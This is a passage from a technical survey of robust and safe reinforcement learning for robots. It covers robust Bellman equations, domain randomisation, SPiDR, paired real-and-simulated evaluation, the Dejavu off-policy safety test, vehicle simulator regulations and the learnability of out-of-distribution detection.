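A computer can solve the equation iteratively. It starts with every $Q$ at zero, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, replaces the old $Q$ values with the results, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it a hundredfold. Each round takes little computation because the dual formulas from the previous section reduce the opponent's search to a search for one number.

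Suppose a delivery robot can take a towpath or a road. Reaching the customer is worth 10, ending up back at the depot is worth 6 and falling into the canal is worth 0. In the simulator, the towpath leads to the customer 98% of the time and into the canal 2% of the time. The road leads to the customer 90% of the time and back to the depot 10% of the time. The towpath is worth 9.8 and the road 9.6, so ordinary training chooses the towpath. If the opponent can move 5 percentage points of probability between the outcomes that the simulator allows for each route, the towpath's value falls to 9.3 and the road's to 9.4, so robust training chooses the road.

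The result changes if the opponent can move probability to any state, as the usual total variation set allows. It can then send 5% of the road trips into the canal as well, which cuts the road's expected value to 9.1 and makes the towpath the better choice again. This opponent lowers the value of every action by a similar amount, however safe the action is. In a long task, optimising against it mainly favours policies that finish quickly.

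### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation works because the opponent's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices anywhere else, a property called $(s,a)$-rectangularity. A weaker version, $s$-rectangularity, keeps the choices separate only between states, so the opponent may have to share one budget among all the actions in a state. Both versions let the computer work backwards one step at a time. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that without rectangularity even computing the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard in general, so researchers expect no efficient method to exist for all cases.

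The drawback is that a rectangular opponent can combine errors that no single real world would contain. Suppose a drone flies through two gates in a steady wind whose direction nobody knows. A wind from the left makes it hit the first gate 10% of the time and has no effect at the second. A wind from the right does the reverse, so the drone fails on 10% of flights in either wind. A rectangular opponent can make the wind blow from the left at the first gate and from the right at the second, which raises the failure rate to 19%. With ten gates that alternate in this way, the drone fails on 41% of flights in a steady wind and on 65% against the rectangular opponent.

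Whether the opponent should be allowed to choose again at each step depends on the disturbance. Chen, Li and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the disturbance can change from step to step, as gusts do, an opponent that chooses again each time is the right model. If the disturbance is unknown but fixed, like the weight of a parcel, the same opponent gives a valid but overcautious answer. Holding the opponent to one choice would be more accurate, but it would merge all the steps into a single problem too large to solve.

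### Averaging over simulators or preparing for the worst

Most robot teams use domain randomisation instead. They run the policy in many copies of the simulator, each with its own settings $\xi$, such as masses, friction and motor strength. If $J_\xi$ is the expected reward with settings $\xi$, $C_\xi$ is the expected safety cost and $d$ is the highest cost allowed, the training problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\xi[J_\xi(\pi)] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_\xi[C_\xi(\pi)] \le d$$

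Worst-case training replaces the two averages with the lowest reward and the highest cost over all settings. This matters when one setting is much harder than the rest. Suppose a four-legged robot falls on 20% of runs on the most slippery of ten simulated floors and never falls on the others. Its average failure rate is 2%, but if the real floor resembles the slippery one, the robot will fall ten times as often.

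Worst-case training guards against this, but it can make a robot move as cautiously on every floor as it would on ice. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises such methods for producing overly conservative policies that perform worse. Worst-case training is also harder to implement. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it usually requires engineers to change their training software substantially, and that the worst setting for the reward may differ from the worst setting for safety.

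Engineers also have to decide how widely to vary the settings. Curcio and colleagues warn that very wide ranges can include tasks that no policy could solve, which makes training noisier and can lower performance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that starts from measured values and widens or narrows each range according to how well the policy performs at the range's edges. The resulting ranges reflect what the policy can handle, which may be more or less than it will face in the real world.

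In an example from As and colleagues, domain randomisation is unsafe even though every simulator is almost right. A policy chooses between two actions. The first leads to a state with high reward and high cost 51% of the time in every simulator and 52% of the time in reality. The second leads there 50% of the time in the simulators and 51% in reality. The safety limit allows 51%. Training selects the first action, which earns more and just meets the limit in simulation, but the policy exceeds the limit in reality. The excess is only as large as the simulator's error, but the same thing can happen whenever safety and reward conflict, because training pushes the policy up to the limit and leaves no margin for that error.

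Wider ranges do not always solve this. In a simulated race car test, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle setting in four stages, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still exceeded the safety limit in a more realistic simulator.

### SPiDR

SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It keeps domain randomisation but adds a penalty in situations where the simulator is likely to be wrong. As and colleagues start from a limit on the real expected cost of a policy $\pi$:

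$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi[C_\xi(\pi)] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the average cost in simulation. In the second, $W_\xi(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that simulator $\xi$ and the real robot would produce after action $a$ in state $s$. The average weights states and actions by how often the policy meets them in simulation. The constant $L_C$ limits how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. A next-state error of $W$ at one step can therefore change the expected future cost by at most $L_C W$, and the formula adds up these bounds over the run.

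Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99, that a displacement of one metre changes the future cost by at most 2, and that the simulators are wrong by 5 millimetres per step. The second term is then 99 × 2 × 0.005, or 0.99. A policy with a simulated cost of 4 would just meet a limit of 5 on the real cost.

Because the second term is an average over the policy's own steps, a training program can account for it at each step. As and colleagues add a penalty to the cost of each step, proportional to the largest error any of the simulators makes there. They prove that any policy that solves the penalised problem has a real expected cost of at most $d$, because the penalised cost in simulation can never be lower than the real cost. The proof assumes that $L_C$ exists, that the simulators' errors are finite and that some policy can meet the penalised limit.

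#### Estimating the penalty

Nobody can calculate this penalty in advance, because both $L_C$ and the simulators' errors depend on the real robot. SPiDR substitutes the disagreement between simulators. At each step of a training run, $n$ simulators with different settings start from the same state, apply the same action and predict the next state. The program measures the variance of the predictions, adds it up over all components of the state, such as joint angles and speeds, and calls the result $v(s,a)$. The cost of the step becomes

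$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Everything else in the training stays the same, so engineers can use SPiDR with common algorithms. In three simulated tasks, eight or more simulators were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and up to 32 made training only slightly slower.

A second theorem uses the disagreement to bound the real error. With high probability, the largest Wasserstein error of any simulator is at most a multiple of $v(s,a)$, plus a multiple of $\varepsilon$, plus a remainder that shrinks as the number of simulators grows. Adding simulators does not reduce the $\varepsilon$ term, because $\varepsilon$ bounds the KL divergence between the real dynamics and the average of the simulators, which is itself a measure of the sim-to-real gap. The theorem also assumes that the possible states lie within a bounded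 region and that the simulators always disagree by some minimum amount. It needs this minimum because $v$ is a variance. Halving the disagreement cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty could otherwise become too small to cover a real error.

The guarantee for the practical version of the algorithm therefore depends on $\lambda$ being large enough to cover all these terms. On a conference poster, As and colleagues call the disagreement "a good heuristic".

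#### Results on two real robots

The team tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles made of tyres. It incurred a cost for leaving the arena and for collisions, where the cost rose with its kinetic energy. The Go1 had to follow speed and direction commands, and it incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint came too close to the end of its range, where the legs can strike each other. The team trained the policies entirely in simulation, using five random seeds, and ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

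SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both robots. Plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots. On the car it also did worse at the task, because its faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality, so SPiDR's extra caution had little effect on reward. Replacing the training algorithm with PPO, another common one, gave the same result on the Go1.

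As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a method for robust and safe reinforcement learning. RAMU followed the commands on the Go1 in only 12% of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR never fell. This is weak evidence about worst-case training in general, because RAMU trained in a single simulator without any randomisation, which the team suspects is why it failed.

Lowering the cost limit in simulation is a simpler way to leave room for error. When the team tried limits of 7.5 and 0 on the car, real costs fell but stayed above the original limit, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the limit of 0. A lower limit also makes a policy equally cautious everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty is high only where the simulators disagree. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly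 upright, where a small push can tip it either way.

The claim that SPiDR is safe on first contact with reality holds only if the first $\lambda$ deployed is large enough, which the engineers have to judge from what they know about the simulator. The team first measures the typical size of $v$ in simulation and picks a range of $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. It then deploys the policy with the largest $\lambda$ and lowers $\lambda$ in further real trials until the real cost is close to the limit. On the car, the candidates ran from 45 to 65, and 45 gave a policy that was both safe and good at the task. In the later simulated tests in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, SPiDR also stayed safe, but its penalty needed tuning for each environment.

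### Limits on the chance of any violation

SPiDR limits the average total cost, but very different behaviour can have the same average. A robot that overextends its joints for 5 steps in every run has the same average cost as one that overextends them for 500 steps in one run out of a hundred and never in the rest. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore limit the highest cost at any step of a run, in the worst case over an ambiguity set. They show that the usual method, which trades reward against a weighted penalty, can miss the best policy for this problem even with only two states. At each update, their own algorithm works on either the reward or the safety limit, whichever is further behind. In theory, its solution exceeds the safety limit by no more than a tolerance that the engineer sets. They tested it in simulation.

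Control engineers often use a chance constraint, which requires the system to stay safe throughout a run with at least a given probability, such as 95%. In the distributionally robust version, this has to hold for every distribution of disturbances in an ambiguity set. Chen, Li and colleagues treat the problem as a game. At each step, the controller sees the state $x$ and chooses a command $u$. The opponent then chooses a distribution $\mu$ for the disturbance $w$ from a Wasserstein ball $\mathbb D$ around the nominal one, and the system moves to $f(x,u,w)$. The best guaranteed probability of staying safe from step $t$ to the end is

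$$V_t(x) = \mathbf 1_S(x)\, \max_u \min_{\mu \in \mathbb D} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mu}\big[V_{t+1}(f(x,u,w))\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1_S(x)$ is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not. The calculation starts at the final step, where the probability is simply 1 or 0, and works backwards. If the nominal distribution is a finite list of recorded disturbances, the dual formula again makes the opponent's problem manageable.

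For a single step, this widens the safety margin. Suppose every recorded gust would leave a drone at least 0.4 metres from a wall. With a radius of 0.02 metres, the opponent can push at most 0.02/0.4, or 5%, of the gusts far enough to cause a collision, so the drone meets a 95% constraint. Over ten steps, each at exactly that distance, the opponent can do this at every step, and the probability of a safe flight falls to 60%. To keep that probability at 95%, the drone would have to stay about 3.9 metres away.

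The backward calculation becomes slow when the state has many components, because the computer has to cover every combination. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore also use barrier certificates, which are functions of the state that are low where the system starts and at least 1 wherever it is unsafe. If the expected value of the function can rise only slightly at each step, whatever the opponent does, the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. For example, a function that starts at 0.01 and rises by at most 0.0002 per step limits the probability of a violation over 100 steps to 3%. Barrier certificates are quicker to compute than the backward calculation but give a looser limit. In two simulated case studies, controllers that allowed for a wrong distribution were much more likely to succeed than controllers that did not.

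### How much data robust learning needs

Theorists have worked out how many simulated transitions a program needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy when the problem has a finite list of states and actions and the simulator can start from any of them. The table uses formulas that Chen, Chi and colleagues present for total variation and χ², and for KL it uses those in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). It assumes a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy whose worst-case total reward is within 1 of the best, on a scale that runs to 100. The KL row also assumes that the rarest transition has a probability of 0.1%. The numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison. Where there is a range, theorists have proved that the lower number is necessary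 and the higher one sufficient.

| Ambiguity set, radius 0.1 | Samples for each state and action |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 1 million |
| Total variation | 100,000 |
| χ² | 11 to 33 million |
| Kullback–Leibler | 11 to 350 million |

Surprisingly, robustness can make learning easier. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the opponent can send the system to the worst possible state 10% of the time at every step. Good and bad states then differ in value by at most about 9, instead of up to 100, so the program has less to learn. This benefit is a by-product of extreme pessimism, since a policy facing such an opponent has little reason to plan far ahead.

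The χ² and KL opponents raise the probability of bad outcomes that the simulator already produces, so small errors in the estimated probability of a rare outcome can grow into large errors in the worst case. A program also has to see a rare transition several times before it can estimate how often it happens. For KL sets, the new bound is 350 million samples in this example, compared with about 100 billion for the best earlier result, but it may still be about 30 times too high. If the KL radius is at least 6.9 in this example, the opponent can always force the worst next state that the simulator allows. The program then only needs to know which states are possible, which takes about 1,000 samples.

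None of these results applies directly to a robot like the Go1. Dividing the range of each of its 12 joints into ten positions gives a trillion combinations, before counting speeds. SPiDR and similar methods use neural networks instead, for which these guarantees do not hold. The samples in the table also come from the nominal distribution, so they cannot show how large the radius should be. If a team builds its nominal model from measurements of the real robot, each sample is a real movement, and even 100,000 for every state and action is too many to collect.

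## The third view: collect real data before trusting the system

Both defences depend on facts about the real world that a simulator cannot supply. A detector whose threshold comes from simulated flights has a guaranteed false-alarm rate only on simulated flights. A DRO certificate holds only if the deployment distribution lies inside the ambiguity set, and somebody has to choose the radius of that set. People who hold the third view conclude that the decision to deploy should rest on data from the real system. They still use simulators to train policies and to reduce the number of real runs, but they do not accept a simulated result on its own as evidence.

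The most direct method is to count failures in real runs. If 3,000 real flights pass without a failure, the calculation used earlier for simulated flights gives the same 0.1% limit, with no extra allowance needed for the gap between simulator and reality. But 3,000 real flights are slow and expensive, and the drone has to make them with a policy not yet shown to be safe. If the real crash rate were 1%, the full test would cause about 30 crashes. Paired evaluation uses a simulator to reduce the number of real runs. Another method, Dejavu, evaluates a new policy from recordings of an older one, so the new policy does not have to act before the decision on whether to use it.

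### Paired runs

In paired evaluation, an engineer runs the policy on the real system and then recreates the same conditions in the simulator. For a robot arm, that means the same object in the same place. The engineer also simulates many more runs under conditions of the same kind. Let $Y_j$ be 1 if real run $j$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $f$ be the same for simulated runs. With $n$ pairs and $N$ further simulated runs, the estimated real failure rate is

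$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(Y_j - f_j)$$

The estimate is the simulated failure rate plus the average difference between reality and simulation in the matched runs. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the added term corrects for the simulator's error, but a worse simulator makes the estimate less precise.

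Suppose a policy fails in 2% of many thousands of simulated runs. In 200 pairs of real and simulated runs, it fails in 10 of the real runs, and the simulator reproduces 4 of those failures and produces no others. The average difference is 6/200, or 3%, so the estimated real failure rate is 2% + 3% = 5%.

The real runs alone also give 10/200, or 5%, but less precisely. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/200}$, or about 1.5 percentage points, for the real runs alone, and $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97/200}$, or about 1.2 points, for the paired estimate. Without a simulator, the engineer would need about 325 real runs to match the paired estimate's precision.

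This works only if the simulator tends to fail in the same runs as the real system. If the 4 simulated failures had all occurred in runs that succeeded in reality, the estimate would still be 5%, but its standard error would be 1.9 percentage points, and the engineer would have done better to ignore the simulator.

The saving also disappears when failures are very rare. If neither the real system nor the simulator fails in any of the 200 pairs, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often the real system fails where the simulator succeeds is still 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs, as many real runs as plain counting needs.

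### Savings in robot experiments

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tests the method, which it calls SureSim, on a real robot arm that picks up objects. The team gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single image. It added over 2,100 objects from a public library of 3D models for the extra simulated runs. Each attempt scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

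One of the policies had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The team tested it on 60 objects at a time, with five real attempts for each, and the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated evaluations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to get an interval that narrow than real testing alone would have. For π0, one of the vision-language-action models described earlier, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim needed over 20% fewer real trials.

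The team then left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped, although the robot, the policy and the simulator had not changed. π0 did well from the three remaining positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences between them. An engineer therefore cannot know how much a simulator will save before running some paired trials.

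Extra simulation helps only up to a point. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated runs, the interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. Better pairs would help more, but repeating the same real attempt can give a different result, which limits how well any simulator can predict it. The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. The team could only approximate this, by removing library objects, such as plates, that had no real counterpart.

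In a related method, control variates, engineers weight the simulator's correction to make the estimate as precise as possible. With unlimited simulated runs, this multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, and one of 0.07 leaves it almost unchanged.

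*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a case of the second kind, a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. With 200 pairs and 400 extra simulated runs, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then used some of the pairs to learn a formula that predicts the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed. This increased the reduction to 6%. *Sim2Val* equates this with 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so the published variances imply only about 6% more.

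Control variates can also give false confidence, because the interval depends on a variance estimated from few pairs. SureSim tested this inside a single simulator, using one lighting setting to stand in for reality and another for the simulation. The results suggested that control-variate intervals could miss the true value more often as the number of simulated runs grew. SureSim's own intervals are proven valid for any number of pairs.

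*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies the correction during training. A reinforcement learning program improves its estimates of future reward by reducing an error measured on recorded steps. This measurement is noisy when there are few real steps. The method subtracts the error computed in simulation for the same states and actions, then adds back the average error over many simulated steps. Since the robot visits different states in simulation, each simulated step must be weighted by how much more or less often it occurs in reality.

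Some newer simulators are video models that learn to predict what a robot's cameras will show. *Physical AI* warns that these have two sources of error, the predicted video and the software that judges whether the robot in it succeeded, and that engineers should check both against paired real outcomes. Such checks can require many trials. One study in the survey, built on the video model Veo, used over 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five two-armed tasks.

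### Dejavu: judging a new policy from an old one's runs

Paired evaluation still requires the untested policy to act in the real world. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* presents Dejavu, which avoids this by using recordings of a baseline policy that already operates safely on the real system. An engineer trains a candidate replacement in a simulator, and Dejavu uses the recordings to determine whether the candidate is safe enough to deploy.

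The recordings show the results of the baseline's choices, so Dejavu reweights them to match the candidate's. Suppose a baseline drone passes a building on the left in 80% of flights and on the right in 20%. In 1,000 flights, it has 8 incidents in 800 flights on the left and 10 in 200 on the right. The candidate would choose each side half the time, so each left-hand flight counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each right-hand flight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted incident rate is (8 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5)/1,000, or 3%, compared with 1.8% for the baseline. The candidate would have this 3% rate because half its flights would carry a 1% risk and half a 5% risk.

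The calculation needs no model of the wind or the building, because both policies face the same real world and its probabilities cancel out. This is importance sampling. Over a run of many steps, the weights multiply:

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(\rho_{0:t}, \rho_{\max})\, c_t$$

Here $\pi$ is the baseline, $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate, $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$, and $H$ is the length of the run. If the weights never reach the cap $\rho_{\max}$, the average of $X$ is the candidate's expected cost on the real system up to step $H$. Dejavu adds an allowance for costs after step $H$. The cap keeps one run with a very large weight from dominating the average.

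#### A limit that is valid whenever the engineer looks

Dejavu has to decide when the recordings are good enough evidence that the candidate's expected cost is below the limit. Its method is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that each recorded run will cost less than the limit. After run $n$, the capital is

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big)$$

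where $Y_n$ is now the weighted cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, $m$ is the limit on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is a stake that the gambler sets before seeing the run. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the bet is fair at best. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 then says that the capital has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. If it does reach $1/\alpha$, Dejavu deploys the candidate, which becomes the new baseline.

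Like the sequential tests described earlier, this one stays valid however often the engineer checks, so Dejavu can stop collecting runs as soon as the capital is high enough.

#### One budget for all future updates

A company that keeps improving its policy will run many such tests. If each had a 5% chance of letting an unsafe policy through, the limit on the chance of at least one such error would reach 100% after 20 tests and guarantee nothing. Dejavu instead sets one limit for all the tests it will ever run. It allots half of that limit to the first baseline, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on, so the shares never exceed the total.

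Dejavu also reuses its error budget and its data. When a candidate passes, the next test can use the error probability assigned to the successful test. If the candidate was safe, that test did not cause an unsafe deployment, so Dejavu can use its share of the budget again. After a long series of successes, each test gets about 65% of the total error budget. When a candidate fails, Dejavu can test the next one on the same recordings, and it sets aside part of the budget for these retries.

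The resulting guarantee covers the whole sequence. The experiments allowed a 7.5% probability of error across all updates and another 2.5% for the chance that the original baseline was unsafe, so with a probability of at least 90%, no policy that Dejavu ever deployed would exceed the cost limit. This guarantee does not depend on the simulator's quality. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more real data to pass it.

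Earlier off-policy safety tests used the same basic idea. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which deploys a candidate only if a bound computed from the old policy's runs is good enough. Their 2019 "Seldonian" algorithms extended the test to other kinds of constraint. These methods fix the amount of data in advance, and their guarantees cover one test at a time, so the chance of at least one unsafe deployment grows with the number of tests.

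#### Experiments with deliberately wrong simulators

Dejavu's designers compared it with three other methods on three tasks: making a simulated animal run fast without exceeding 3.21 metres per second, reaching a goal without entering hazard zones, and moving around a small grid of frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The training simulators were optimistic. On the lake, a move succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in "production". In the other tasks, the motors were 10% to 30% stronger in production than in training. The production environments were also simulated, so the results do not show how Dejavu performs on a real robot.

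The team ran each method 20 times per task. The table summarises the results.

| Method | How it trains and deploys | Safety in production | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | trains in simulation, deploys only after its test | within its guarantee on all tasks | highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | trains in simulation with a penalty, deploys without a test | stayed safe | lower than Dejavu |
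| HCPI | trains and tests on production data | stayed safe | barely improved |
| CPO | trains directly in production | often exceeded the limit | highest |

Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% limit. Even if none of them had deployed an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### What Dejavu costs

Dejavu's guarantee depends on a safe baseline, which a company with a new kind of robot may not have. In the running and hazard tasks, the original baseline also came from a simulator, where the team trained it under a stricter cost limit before confirming its safety with 256 runs in production. On the lake, the baseline was a fixed policy that favoured one action, and the team confirmed its safety in the same way. A company that tested a baseline this way on a real robot would take, at least once, the risk that Dejavu is meant to remove.

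The candidate also has to resemble the baseline. If the baseline always passes the building on the left, its recordings contain no information about passing on the right. Small differences also compound, because the weights multiply. If the candidate were 5% more likely than the baseline to choose the recorded action at each step, the weight would be about 130 after 100 steps. The training program therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the baseline, so a policy can change a lot only through a series of updates.

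A subtler problem is that Dejavu undercounts the cost of any run whose weight exceeds the cap, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The proof assumes that no weight exceeds the cap, but some did in the experiments, where the cap was about 2.7. The average capped weight would be 1 if the cap never applied, but it was 0.80 in the running task, 0.92 in the hazard task and 0.98 on the lake. The designers prove an upper bound on the missing cost, but it is loose. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step of the running task, the missing cost could be as high as 20, while the safety limit is 5. The policies stayed safe in the tests, but the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

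Dejavu also needs a lot of data. Even a candidate that never broke the speed limit in the running task would need about 425 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test, because the calculation must allow for rare runs with a very high cost. A candidate with an expected cost of 4, still under the limit of 5, would need at least 2,100 runs. Over the whole experiment, Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million production steps in the running task, or about 53 hours for a controller that acts 50 times a second. It used 8.7 million in the hazard task and 0.8 million on the lake.

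Rare failures would require even more data. If a crash can happen only once per flight, certifying a candidate at a crash rate below 0.1% with the same cap and budget would take over 21,000 crash-free baseline flights. That is several times as many flights as testing the candidate directly would take, but the safe baseline would fly all of them.

Finally, Dejavu assumes that runs are independent and that the real environment does not change. Recordings from summer flights would not show whether a candidate is safe in winter storms. The designers list changing conditions and systems that run without resets as future work.

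### What vehicle regulators require of a simulator

Regulators of automated vehicles accept simulation as part of the evidence, on condition that the manufacturer shows the simulator to be credible. The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval, the check that a vehicle design must pass before sale, for fully automated vehicles. The regulation lists five properties of a credible simulator:

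- capability: what it can do, and the risks of using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the vehicle and its design domain

To show that the simulator is accurate, the manufacturer compares simulated results with real measurements, such as the car's position, its speed and the moment it starts to brake. The test scenarios must cover as much of the design domain as possible. The manufacturer must also identify the parameters that affect the results most and estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and modelling assumptions. It then calculates how uncertain the simulated results are and, where necessary, adds safety margins. It documents all of this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the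 documents and may run its own physical tests.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to set and justify how closely the simulator must match reality. A good match on speed and braking does not establish the failure rate, since a simulator could reproduce every braking curve and still omit the cyclist behind the parked lorry. The safety margins play a similar role to the radius in DRO, but the regulation gives no formula for them.

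Real-world evidence is a separate requirement. The approval tests include a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must report serious accidents without delay and show every year that the vehicles' safety is consistent with the assessment before sale. In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking but left the section on simulators unchanged.

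In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. They must also provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and monitor performance after deployment. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, reports that Japan's representative described the drafts in March as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

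Draft Regulation No. 185, the type-approval part of the package, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, asked for public comments on a parallel global regulation to help form the US position. An existing United Nations regulation on driver assistance, where a human stays responsible for the car, has its own annex on simulator credibility.

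GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists guidance on applying the new rules, including what evidence to provide, as a draft due for further revision in September. A UN workshop has also discussed letting manufacturers replace some physical tests with virtual ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open questions include how to define levels of credibility and how to handle uncertainties and safety margins.

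## Can a detector see the changes that cause failures?

The case for the drone's detector assumed that it would recognise nine gusts in ten, and conformal calibration cannot confirm this. People who favour detection need some other reason to expect that dangerous conditions, including ones nobody has listed, will look unusual.

### What a detector can learn from normal data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when this kind of learning is possible at all. In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ normal inputs and no unfamiliar ones. In use, an unknown share of the inputs comes from some other distribution, and the detector has to pick these out. Detection is learnable if one algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error as $n$ grows:

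$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h} R_D(h) \;\le\; \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

Here $R_D$ is the error rate, and the infimum is the lowest error that any available detector $h$ could reach. The inequality must hold for every combination $D$ of normal and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Ordinary learning theory can offer guarantees that hold for every distribution because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection has no such guarantee.

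The simplest obstacle is overlap between normal and dangerous images. Suppose 10% of normal camera images show thick fog, and 50% of the images from a dangerous situation, such as smoke from a burning car, look exactly the same. If 5% of all images are dangerous, the detector should accept foggy-looking images, because it would then wrongly accept 2.5% of all images, whereas rejecting them would wrongly reject 9.5%. If half of all images are dangerous, it should reject them, because the error is then 5% instead of 25%. The training data contain only normal images, so they are the same in both cases, and no algorithm can make the right choice both times, however many images it receives.

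Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even if no unfamiliar input ever coincides with a normal one. This happens when the number of possible inputs is infinite and the detectors can draw only boundaries of limited complexity, as neural networks of a fixed size generally do. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but for a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the number has more than 360,000 digits. In the simplest finite case, detection is learnable only if the family of detectors includes almost every way of dividing the inputs into normal and unfamiliar.

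Fang and colleagues' positive results hold only under restrictions on what the detector may face. If there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, for example, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be close to optimal on the normal data and on every unfamiliar distribution under consideration. They conclude that engineers should not expect a universal method and should design different detectors for different uses.

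### Milder conditions

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability. The stricter definition requires that engineers can say in advance how many normal examples are enough. Under the looser one, called non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distributions.

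Even this looser goal is impossible to guarantee if separation is the only assumption. If one of a million numbered signals is dangerous and the rest are normal and equally common, at least 99.9% of the signals are still unseen after 1,000 normal examples. A detector that rejects unseen signals will reject nearly all normal inputs, and one that accepts them will always miss the dangerous signal. More examples would help, but the number of signals could be far larger than a million. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, no learning rule can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every separated pair of distributions. When $\alpha$ is 5%, this bound is 4.75%, only slightly below the 5% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

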